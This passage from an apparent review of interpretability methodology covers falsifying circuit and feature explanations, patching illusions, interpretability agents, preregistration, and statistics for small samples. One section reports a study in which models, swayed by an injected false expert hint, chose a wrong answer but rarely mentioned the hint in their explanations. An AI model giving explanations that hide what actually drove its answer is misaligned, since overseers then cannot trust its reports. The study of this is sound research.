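To test the explanations, the team turned them into proofs of accuracy. A program builds the idealised network that an explanation describes, calculates the margin by which the right answer's logit exceeds the others, and works out how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must be right. Across 100 networks, the card-sorting explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0 per cent. The combined explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to run every pair. For about half, it guaranteed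 nothing. Many of that half did not fit the explanation, for instance because their neurons used different heights.

A guarantee of 0 per cent does not refute an explanation, because the program may have allowed for larger differences than necessary, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. But they also repeated the interventions used by Stander's team, this time on a network that the card-sorting explanation could not fit, and found effects in the same direction. The original results therefore gave the explanation little support, although different results could have refuted it.

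So the observations in both earlier papers still hold. The neurons do follow particular matrices, and they do sort shuffles by where cards go. But each paper was wrong to claim it had the complete algorithm. The combined account is also incomplete, since it explains only about half of the networks.

### Induction heads and the meaning of in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's use of its prompt to do things that its weights alone would not let it do. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that much of this ability comes from induction heads, the copying heads that complete "Harry" with "Potter". The paper defined these heads by this narrow kind of copying, then presented evidence that they do much more, including in large models.

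"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Most researchers now use the term to mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, a model should answer "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, applied both measures to 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry information about what the task is. To find the function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task and inserted the average into a prompt whose examples had scrambled answers. They then checked whether the right answer became more likely.

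Ablating induction heads did lower accuracy on tasks with examples. However, heads with high induction scores also tend to have fairly high function vector scores, and vice versa, so some of the ablated heads served both functions. With the top 2 per cent of function vector heads spared, ablating induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm. On the 2022 measure, ablating induction heads did more harm than ablating function vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the difference shrank as models grew.

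This shows which heads a trained model uses, but not which it needed in order to learn. In the models whose training the researchers could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started as induction heads, so the copying that induction heads do might be a necessary stage of learning.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model without rewarding copying. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair in the same text, they left the second token out of the training loss, which excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens from the loss. The model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than an ordinary model's.

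The new model differed from the ordinary model by a statistically significant amount on 19 of the 28 tasks where the answer is in the prompt, such as picking the one object out of a list, and did worse on 17 of those. On tasks where the answer isn't in the prompt, including translation, it differed significantly on 21 of 34 and did better on 13 of those. It named 42.3 per cent of capital cities correctly, compared with 29.6 per cent for the ordinary model, but matched only 1.4 per cent of musicians to their instruments, compared with 23.7 per cent.

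The musician task has only four possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples, and a model can score points by copying it. When the researchers removed examples that contained the right answer, the new model did better on 20 of the 21 tasks that showed a significant difference. So the choice of examples can change whether a task seems to depend on copying.

The experiment does not rule out a role for copying in learning, because the new model still had some weaker induction heads. A stricter version that left out 52.5 per cent of tokens did worse on most tasks that need a new answer, although it translated better. Şahin and colleagues attribute this to the stricter rule, which also discards many tokens that only resemble earlier ones.

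The 2022 claim has therefore been narrowed. Induction heads help models predict later tokens in long texts, partly because ordinary text often repeats itself, and they help with tasks whose answers are in the prompt. In larger models, they matter much less for learning a new task from examples. Testing more prompts with only one of the two measures would not have revealed this.

### Circuits that look specialised

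A model may handle rare and common words by the same mechanism even if the circuit extracted from prompts with rare words has different connections from the one extracted from prompts with common words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a difference implies a separate mechanism and found that it doesn't always.

In their pure copying task, the input is five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model must produce the target. The team sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a fifth, mixed condition. They extracted a circuit three times per condition for each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. The extraction method, ACDC, tests connections one at a time and removes those whose removal barely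 changes the model's output.

The circuits did differ by band. In the largest model, circuits for the rarest words kept 3.2 per cent of the model's connections, compared with 2.5 per cent for the most common words. Two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 per cent of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6 per cent for two from different bands. The difference is small but larger than chance would explain.

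The team ran a transfer test to find out whether it mattered. They started with a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions, added others from one band's circuit, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. If the added connections served a special mechanism for rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others, so 97 per cent of the benefit transferred. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 point. Across the five models, between 81 and 97 per cent of the benefit transferred.

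These percentages may be somewhat too high. The paper describes the added connections as found in a single condition, but in all five models the gain equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that the additions included connections shared by two, three or four conditions, which would help several bands. A simpler comparison, using complete circuits, avoids the problem. In the largest model, these circuits averaged 88 per cent accuracy on their own band and 86 per cent on the others.

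Another result from that model fits less well, because circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on rare ones. The team attributes this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections that the others use. A second task, subject-verb agreement, supports this explanation. In that task, the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the gap was reversed in four of the five models.

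Much of the variation between circuits comes from the extraction itself. When the team extracted three circuits from the same band of the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three, but each circuit worked about equally well on the others' test prompts. If several connections can perform the same function, small differences in the prompts can determine which one ACDC keeps.

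A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it can detect specialisation when it exists. The team therefore built a positive control, a case with a known difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The models had to either copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The same extraction and transfer tests then detected the difference in both structure and function.

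The control shows that the method can detect a large difference in a small model. In the Pythia models, the method could reliably detect an advantage on a circuit's own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could not detect specialisation at particular tokens or in features inside a component.

The way researchers score a circuit also affects their results. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This scoring method raised the accuracy of the largest model's core by 85 percentage points. Even an incomplete circuit then looks nearly perfect, so a transfer test is unlikely to find a difference.

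Bayat Makou and colleagues have shown that inferring separate mechanisms for rare and common words from these circuits would mean mistaking an artefact of extraction for a finding. The same concern applies to the IOI circuits that Franco and colleagues found to cluster by name order. They did not run each cluster's circuits on the other cluster's prompts, so their case for two mechanisms depends on the different signals they traced, not on the clusters alone.

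### A dispute about patching along one direction

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a result is an artefact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines a form of resample ablation that changes an activation only along a single direction. If the model's answer then changes as expected, researchers often conclude that the direction represents the concept they are studying.

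A component with two activations shows what can go wrong. On prompt A they are (1, 0), and on prompt B they are (−1, 0). The first number differs between the prompts, but later layers ignore it. Later layers do read the second number, but it is zero on both prompts. Now patch from A into B along the diagonal direction, which gives equal weight to both numbers:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt, and the model's answer may change. The patch has turned a difference the model ignores into a signal it uses. S2 hacking similarly happens because an intervention creates a situation that does not arise when the model runs normally.

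Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 small. One seemed to encode the order of the names in IOI sentences, although it was in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further checks and seemed to represent name order genuinely. One of their checks splits a direction into a part that doesn't affect later layers and a part that does, then patches along only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, they call the original result an illusion.

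Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this check would also reject genuine directions. Their example is a tiny network from the original paper. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects it. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5. By the reply's calculation, patching along the second part alone changes it only to 1.8.

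But this shortfall comes from the length of the vector. The patching formula replaces a component exactly only if the direction has length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has length 0.45. When the vector is scaled to length 1, patching changes the three units to 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output to 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the parts, but they say that rescaling makes the apparent illusion larger, whereas in this example it removes the illusion.

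Their broader point, which does not depend on the example, is that a genuine direction can include a part that later layers ignore, so such a part does not by itself make a direction illusory. They also criticise the evidence from GPT-2 small. Patching in the suspect layers changed the model's answer as intended in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, whereas they had reached about 85 per cent in work on another model. They interpret the low rate as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had relied on a more sensitive measure, the change in the margin by which the model favoured the right name.

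The remaining disagreement is about what a successful patch is evidence for. Wu and colleagues consider a route that is active only under patching to still be a fact about the network. That is reasonable if the claim is only that changing this direction changes the answer. But the patch alone does not show that the model uses the direction to track name order, because the model may never use that route on ordinary prompts. An experimenter can check for this by running the model without patching and seeing whether the part that later layers read changes with the order of the names.

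Even that may not be conclusive. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same algebra could describe two real signals that normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, because such pairs would have to exist in almost every layer of a certain type that lies between two communicating components. Their argument is plausible, but it does not rule out such a pair in a given layer.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

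Sometimes two circuits pass the same tests and neither result is an error. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 for circuits that can perform the IOI task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4 per cent of the model's total, and shared only 96. Both chose the right name every time. Removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, slightly below chance.

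The team went on to find 20 such circuits, and the more it found, the fewer connections they all shared. One circuit had just three connections. Even these were not essential, because the team could forbid any one of them and still find another circuit that worked well.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model normally has several distinct mechanisms for the task, which share few connections and are partly redundant. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that many circuits can do the task. A circuit passes if it scores the right name above the wrong one, which is much easier than matching the model's probabilities or its mistakes. The search can also return any set of connections that gives the right answers, so it may find routes that the full model hardly relies on.

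A harder test might eliminate some of the candidates. The errors that Zhang and colleagues collected would be a good place to start, since two circuits that give the same output on every prompt GPT-2 gets right may differ on the prompts it gets wrong. But more than one circuit may still match the model perfectly. Méloux and colleagues, whose work Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise, listed every possible circuit in small networks that compute simple logical functions. They found many circuits that made no errors, and often several valid interpretations of the same circuit.

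A second circuit is compatible with the finding that the first is sufficient to choose the right name. But it undermines the claim that the first is the only mechanism, unless someone finds an input or intervention on which the two circuits differ and the model agrees with the first.

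## Stating what would refute a finding and searching for it

To choose between two explanations, researchers need an input for which they lead to different predictions. Researchers can wait for one to turn up, or they can work out what each explanation rules out and search for inputs that produce it.

Feature labels need a search for counterexamples because the usual evidence for them consists only of passages that activate the feature. Neuronpedia, a public website of feature explanations, describes one feature of Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B as detecting English negative contractions that use "n't". *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the feature responds to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't". Every passage that activates the feature fits Neuronpedia's broader description, so reading more of them would not have exposed the mistake.

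An explanation can be wrong in two ways. In a false positive, it predicts that the feature will fire and the feature stays silent. In a false negative, the feature fires where the explanation predicts silence. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 passages contain a contraction with "n't", and 150 of those contain "can't". With invented counts, the results for the label "n't contractions" might be:

| | Feature fires | Feature stays silent |
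|---|---|---|
| Label predicts firing | 150 | 850 (false positives) |
| Label predicts silence | 10 (false negatives) | 8,990 |

The label accounts for 150 of the 160 firings, so its recall is 94 per cent. But only 150 of the 1,000 firings it predicts happen, so its precision is 15 per cent. Changing the label to "can't" raises precision to 100 per cent and leaves recall at 94 per cent. A researcher who tests only passages on which the feature fires would give both labels the same score, and would give "English text" a perfect one. Overall accuracy is little help either, because it is 91 per cent even for the bad label, since most passages contain no contraction and don't activate the feature.

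(Some papers use these terms the other way round. They treat the feature as a detector of a concept, so they call it a false positive when the feature fires and the concept is absent.)

Labels this broad are easy to find. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate it, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature, supposedly for third-person singular verbs, responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) describes many features that share one explanation, which therefore cannot predict which of them will fire on a given input.

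### Searching among similar sentences

To find false positives, a tester needs passages that do not activate the feature, but choosing them at random works poorly. In the example above, 20 random passages of this kind would include fewer than two with a contraction. The label would be right about the rest only because they are unrelated to it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, raised this concern about random counterexamples in 2024.

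Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that do not activate a feature but resemble ones that do. If "I can't find my keys" activates the feature, a useful comparison might be "I don't have my keys". They report that tests with such sentences expose biases in existing methods of explaining features.

They also changed how explanations are written and revised. Their format divides an explanation into components, which suits a feature that responds to several unrelated things. A counterexample to one component need not count against the others. They revise explanations iteratively using a tree search, in which one explanation branches into several rewrites and promising rewrites branch again, so an early mistake does not commit the whole search to one line of revision. They found that both the format and the tree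 improved the quality of explanations.

### Agents that test and revise explanations

SAGE gives a language model control over the whole process. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes several explanations. For each one, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, runs the sentence through the model under study, and checks the feature's activation. It can then accept, reject or refine the explanation, or test it again with a different sentence.

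For the contraction feature, the tests included "won't" and "don't", and neither activated the feature. The system narrowed the explanation to the "'t" after "can", and found that changes in punctuation and line breaks made little difference. For a feature that responds to locks in computer code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once, the system tried "He turned the lock on the door." The feature did not respond, so the final explanation excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

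Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They used two measures:

- **Generative accuracy.** A language model writes new sentences from the explanation alone. The score is the share that activate the feature at least half as strongly as its strongest known example. Averaged over the 12 layers, it rose from 0.30 to 0.59.
- **Predictive accuracy.** A language model uses the explanation to predict activations on held-out text. The score is the correlation with the real activations, which rose from 0.64 to 0.71 on average and did not rise at all in one layer.

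SAGE's larger gain is in generative accuracy, which is the easier measure to satisfy because it detects false positives but not false negatives. A narrow explanation can therefore score well. If a feature fired on every kind of date, the label "the phrase '12 May'" would score close to 1. Predictive accuracy also falls when an explanation misses firings, and SAGE improves it only modestly. SAGE probably removes many false positives, but the results are weaker evidence that its explanations cover everything the features respond to.

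Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave a similar agent the components of six published circuits, including the one for IOI, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, proposed three to five hypotheses at a time and chose experiments to distinguish between them. It could write its own prompts, such as "Mark wrote and James read the letter, Mark then handed it to". It used an average of 4.5 rounds of experiments per component.

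The agent's explanations matched the published ones about as often as those from a simpler system that prompted the same language model once with a fixed set of results. Letting the agent choose its inputs therefore did not consistently help on this measure.

However, a match with the published answer does not prove that the experiments led to it, because Claude showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial cues. The published answer may also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then ran 150 passages of varied text through the model and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

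That is still far more often than we would expect from a head with no preference, on passages of any length, so the description is partly right. But it is too strong as a general account of the head, and anyone grading the agent against it would have marked a reasonable doubt as an error. Haklay and colleagues propose checking instead whether components with the same description are interchangeable in the model. This check needs no published answer, though they say it does not solve every problem they found.

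### Fixing the test before seeing the data

A person or agent who writes both an explanation and its tests may favour tests the explanation will pass. One safeguard is to state in advance which results would count against the explanation.

In their 2026 study of supposed reasoning features, Ma and colleagues set three requirements. A reasoning feature should fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It should not fire on other text merely because that text contains wording such as "therefore". It should keep firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

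Counterexamples also had to meet numerical thresholds. If a feature's strongest activation on the original reasoning passages is 20, a passage without reasoning is a counterexample when its activation exceeds 10, and a paraphrase of reasoning is one when its activation stays below 1. Borderline activations, from 1 to 10, don't count as either kind. The search could end early once it had found three counterexamples of each kind.

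A persistent search might find three counterexamples of each kind even for a good label. If the coffee-word feature that Ronge and colleagues tested survived the same search, the failure of all 248 supposed reasoning features would be stronger evidence against their labels.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, which the ICML conference listed in 2026, proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate:

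1. **Predict.** Derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register the test before generating the test data, and apply it to networks that played no part in forming the idea.
2. **Intervene.** Change the mechanism inside the networks, with controls, and measure how the effect varies with the size of the change.
3. **Validate.** Check whether the claim still holds under different conditions, without adjusting any settings.

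Bugaud applied this procedure to a mechanism in Elman networks, which are simple networks that process a sequence one step at a time. The mechanism involves parts of the network's state that do not vary with the input. On 300 fresh networks, the registered test reached 97.8 per cent precision and 92.0 per cent recall. All 393 interventions on the mechanism broke it as predicted, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed the thresholds registered in advance.

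This is strong evidence for a claim about a population of small networks. Someone studying a single released model has no fresh copies to test and would have to test the model on fresh inputs instead.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied fixed rules to the harder question of whether a language model's explanation of an answer it has already given draws on what caused that answer. To create a known cause, Eftekharizadeh added to multiple-choice questions a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

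The main experiment looked for a direction in the activations that encodes which option the expert named. It then erased that direction and measured whether the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation shifted as it would have if the expert had named a different option. For comparison, it repeated this with a random direction of typical geometry and with a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels of the expert's choice.

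Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into a set for developing the method, a set for settling the remaining choices and a test set to analyse once. Under the rules, the method passed only if its effect was distinguishable from zero and the control effect was clearly less than half as large. If the method failed on the test set, nobody could try another in its place, because trying methods until one works is itself a search for a favourable result.

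In Llama 3.2 3B, the direction encoded the expert's choice very accurately, and erasing it had a larger effect than erasing the random direction. With only that control, a researcher could have reported a positive finding. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so the result failed. None of the three main models passed. The scrambled-label control is not a perfect match, because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the method compares.

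Eftekharizadeh later added Llama 3.2 1B under the same rules. Erasing the direction in this model had an effect distinguishable from zero on the questions used to settle the method but not on the test questions, which shows why a separate test set was useful. Replacing the value along the direction instead of erasing it did pass. However, this intervention changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, which could explain its larger effect. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and this problem without changing the rules.

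A threshold fixed in advance can still be easy to meet. Another of the rules required the control's effect to stay within 10 per cent of the effect of actually changing the expert's choice. Every comparison passed, which is unsurprising because the largest effect of the real direction in the main experiment was only 0.28 per cent. Passing therefore provides little evidence for the claim, and Eftekharizadeh treats the rule only as a check on the comparison.

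Likewise, a failed test means only that the experiment has not established that the explanation uses the expert's choice. The model might use that choice through another route that the experiment did not cover.

Researchers could register how much testing they will do as well as the test's criteria. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), a pilot experiment can predict how much testing a claim about a mechanism will need, so a team can commit to that amount beforehand, as in a clinical trial. The team then cannot quietly stop as soon as the results look good.

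### When a revision is only a patch

If researchers revise an explanation after every counterexample, they may end up with one that fits every past result but predicts nothing new. Some of SAGE's explanations come close to this. One includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Ingolstadt", "Amsterdam" and "hamster", which looks more like a list of test results than a description of the feature. The revised explanation of the contraction feature allows for "occasional spillover", so hardly any stray activation could count against it.

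An odd explanation can still be correct, since networks have no obligation to use tidy categories. "Hates" in film titles is a strange thing for a feature to respond to, but texts written from that explanation did activate it. Tidiness is therefore a poor test, and success on fresh inputs is a better one. A workable rule is:

1. Write down the old and new explanations, without phrases such as "occasional spillover" unless they come with a number.
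2. List the kinds of input on which the two make different predictions, leaving out the cases that prompted the revision.
3. Run a fresh sample of those inputs. The revision is useful if it is right clearly more often than the old explanation.

After the failures on "won't" and "don't", "n't contractions" could be revised to "n't contractions except 'won't' and 'don't'" or to "'can't' only". The first revision makes the same predictions as the original for every other word, so testing it on other words cannot show that it is an improvement. The second also predicts that the feature will stay silent on "isn't", "couldn't" and "haven't". If the feature stays silent on 97 of 100 new passages containing such words, the second revision has correctly predicted something that the earlier failures did not already show. If the feature fires on most of them, the first revision was closer to the truth,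 and the researcher should look for what "won't" and "don't" have in common.

The sample has to include both inputs on which the new explanation predicts the feature will fire and inputs on which it predicts the feature will not. Otherwise a revised explanation could pass the test by being so narrow that it misses most of what the feature does. It is also sensible to have a different person or language model choose the inputs, since the author of an explanation may overlook the same cases twice.

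The rule treats a reduction in scope differently. Changing "fires on dates" to "fires on dates in Wikipedia text" removes the prediction about server logs without replacing it. This may be the honest thing to do, but it doesn't make the claim more accurate on the inputs it still covers. Researchers should say how much scope they have given up. If half the text people want to use the feature on is now out of scope, a 95 per cent score on the rest will be much less useful to them than it sounds.

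Adding components to a circuit until it reproduces the known failures is the equivalent of a patch. The 63 additions that Zhang and colleagues made to the IOI circuit were more than a patch, because they also worked on new prompts.

If researchers revise an explanation again after seeing its results on fresh inputs, those inputs no longer provide an independent test. The researchers then need either new inputs or a statistical correction for reusing the old ones.

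## How many inputs are enough, and when new ones should change the finding

Suppose the date feature's label is now "a number before a month name", and a researcher checks 300 random firings from Wikipedia without finding a counterexample. The label may still be wrong about some firings, because a sample of 300 can easily miss a rare failure.

If the label is wrong about a share p of firings, the chance that n independent firings all fit it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The upper 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

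$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 operations. The rule divides three by the number of cases to give an approximate 95 per cent upper limit on the complication rate. If a feature's label fits all 300 observed firings, the upper limit on the label's error rate is 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 firings without an error. A single counterexample among the 300 contradicts a claim that the label always holds, but it raises the limit only to about 1.6 per cent.

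A test that finds no failures is also less reassuring the more people will use the model. If the true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, a test of 300 inputs has a 74 per cent chance of finding no failures, but 1,000 later inputs have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to forecast how risky the worst of many future queries will be. In a test on 7,725 queries, consisting of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, estimates from 30 per cent of the queries reliably forecast the risk for the rest. Both parts came from the same collection, so the test does not show how well the forecast works on unfamiliar queries.

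Circuits don't simply pass or fail, because each prompt gives a score for how far the circuit's output diverges from the model's. For such scores, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved an upper bound on a chosen percentile. The researcher sorts n scores and takes the one slightly above the chosen percentile p, by a margin ε. The chance that this score is at least as high as the true percentile is

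$$F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)\,n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big)$$

where F<sub>Binom</sub> is the cumulative binomial distribution. One row of their table covers the 99th percentile with a margin of half a percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, which takes 1,049 prompts. The score to use is then the sixth largest. About ten of the 1,049 scores should lie above the true 99th percentile, and the sixth largest is too low only if five or fewer do, which happens about 5 per cent of the time.

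With 299 prompts, the largest score gives the same confidence as the sixth largest score in the larger sample, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule. The larger sample is useful because its sixth largest score is usually a much tighter limit.

The million pairs in the worst-case search on the IOI circuit reuse the same prompts, so they are not independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest counting them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives 93.4 per cent confidence for the same percentile and margin. The bound also does not limit the scores of the worst 1 per cent of prompts. In that search, the 99th percentile was 9.25 and the worst pair scored 14.64.

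### Kinds of input that nobody has seen yet

A researcher may also want to know how much of a feature's behaviour the sample missed. Suppose they sort 1,000 firings by date format, such as "12 May 1940" or "May 12th", and find 40 formats, 14 of which appear only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share as the fraction of the sample that appears exactly once, which here is 14 / 1,000. The next firing therefore has about a 1.4 per cent chance of showing a new format.

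Any of the 1,000 firings could have come last. The last one would have shown a new format only if no other firing in the sample had that format, and 14 of the 1,000 firings meet that condition.

This estimate can be imprecise. Its mean squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case, where n is the number of firings (*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, 2017). For 1,000 firings, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true share, even with a very large sample (*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, 2014).

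*STADS* (2018) applies such estimates to fuzzers, programs that look for errors in other software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. It treats each path through the code as a species that an ecologist might find. In a week-long test of an image library, 973 million inputs found 5,392 paths and no crashes. The estimated total was 5,408 paths, based on how many paths had appeared once or twice:

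$$\text{unseen kinds} \approx \frac{(\text{kinds seen once})^2}{2 \times (\text{kinds seen twice})}$$

If 7 of the date formats appeared twice, the formula gives an estimate of 14² / 14 = 14 unseen formats. Together they would make up only about 1.4 per cent of firings.

*STADS* shows that the chance of finding a new species is an upper bound on the chance of exposing a new error. But the bound covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the fuzzer never makes large files, a long run without errors is no evidence about errors that only large files cause.

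The fuzzer must also keep sampling in the same way. Many fuzzers instead concentrate on inputs similar to those that recently led to something new. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, so an engineer might need to test for orders of magnitude longer than the estimates imply. The 3/n rule has the same limitation. An agent like SAGE chooses each sentence based on earlier results, so 300 failed attempts to find a counterexample do not show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

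### How many things a human neuron responds to

Neuroscientists have used a small set of inputs to draw conclusions about thousands of untested ones. In patients with electrodes in their brains, some neurons responded to different pictures of one celebrity but not to about 100 pictures of other people and things. One possible explanation was that each neuron represents a single person or object.

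Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, tested this idea with recordings of 1,425 units, each treated as one neuron, from 11 patients. An average session covered 42 neurons and 88 pictures. If each neuron responded to just one of 10,000 familiar objects, a given neuron would have less than a 1 per cent chance of responding to any of the 88 pictures. Only about one session in three would then include a responsive neuron, but the average session had 7.9.

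The team used such counts, including the neurons that never responded, to estimate that a neuron responds to between 0.2 and 1 per cent of pictures. At 0.54 per cent, a neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of the 10,000 to 30,000 objects an adult recognises.

The calculation assumed that all neurons respond to the same share of pictures. With a share of 0.54 per cent, 15.9 neurons should have responded in a typical session, twice the number that did. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found that a single share fitted newer data extremely poorly. In the hippocampus, a model with two groups of neurons fitted well, with 7 per cent of neurons responding to 2.6 per cent of pictures and the other 93 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

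For an adult who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, these figures mean that most neurons respond to about 10 to 30 objects and a few respond to hundreds. The earlier average described neither group well. The neurons that respond during an experiment are also a biased sample. With 100 pictures, the 7 per cent would supply about two fifths of the neurons that respond. Researchers who study only the features that fire on their probing data similarly over-represent features that fire often.

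### What these limits assume

Each of these limits holds only if future inputs come from the distribution the researcher sampled, so 300 firings without a failure on Wikipedia text put no limit on the failure rate in server logs. Importance weighting cannot correct for this, because the sample contained no logs.

The inputs must also be independent. Suppose a researcher picks 15 sentence templates at random and makes 20 prompts from each. If failure depends only on the template, the 300 prompts provide no more evidence than 15 would, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 18 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

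### Checking results as they arrive

New inputs often arrive in batches, and researchers may want to retest the finding after each one. Repeating an ordinary significance test this way makes them too likely to reject a true claim. A single test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If researchers repeat the test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 19 per cent, and it keeps rising with more batches. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that p-values and ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the data influence the decision to stop.

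E-values avoid this problem. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains them in terms of betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a claim at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the gambler should not expect a profit, so a large profit is evidence against the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the date feature misses at most 5 per cent of dates, and the researcher wants to detect a miss rate of 15 per cent. After each date, they multiply the running total by the probability of the result at 15 per cent divided by its probability at 5 per cent:

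- For a miss, 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.
- For a hit, 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.895.

If the true rate is 5 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895, which is 1. If the rate is lower, the average is below 1. Ville's inequality guarantees that the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 if the claim is true. The researcher can therefore check after every input and reject the claim as soon as the total reaches 20.

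| Misses in 40 dates | Total |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 17 |
| 7 | 56 |
| 8 | 187 |

By the e-value, eight misses in 40 dates are clearly enough to reject the claim, but five are not. An ordinary test planned for exactly 40 dates would reject it at five misses, with a p-value of 0.048. The e-value requires more evidence because the researcher may stop at any time.

A researcher who sets a maximum number of inputs in advance can use a lower threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate this threshold. The researcher can still stop early but may lose the guarantee by continuing past the maximum.

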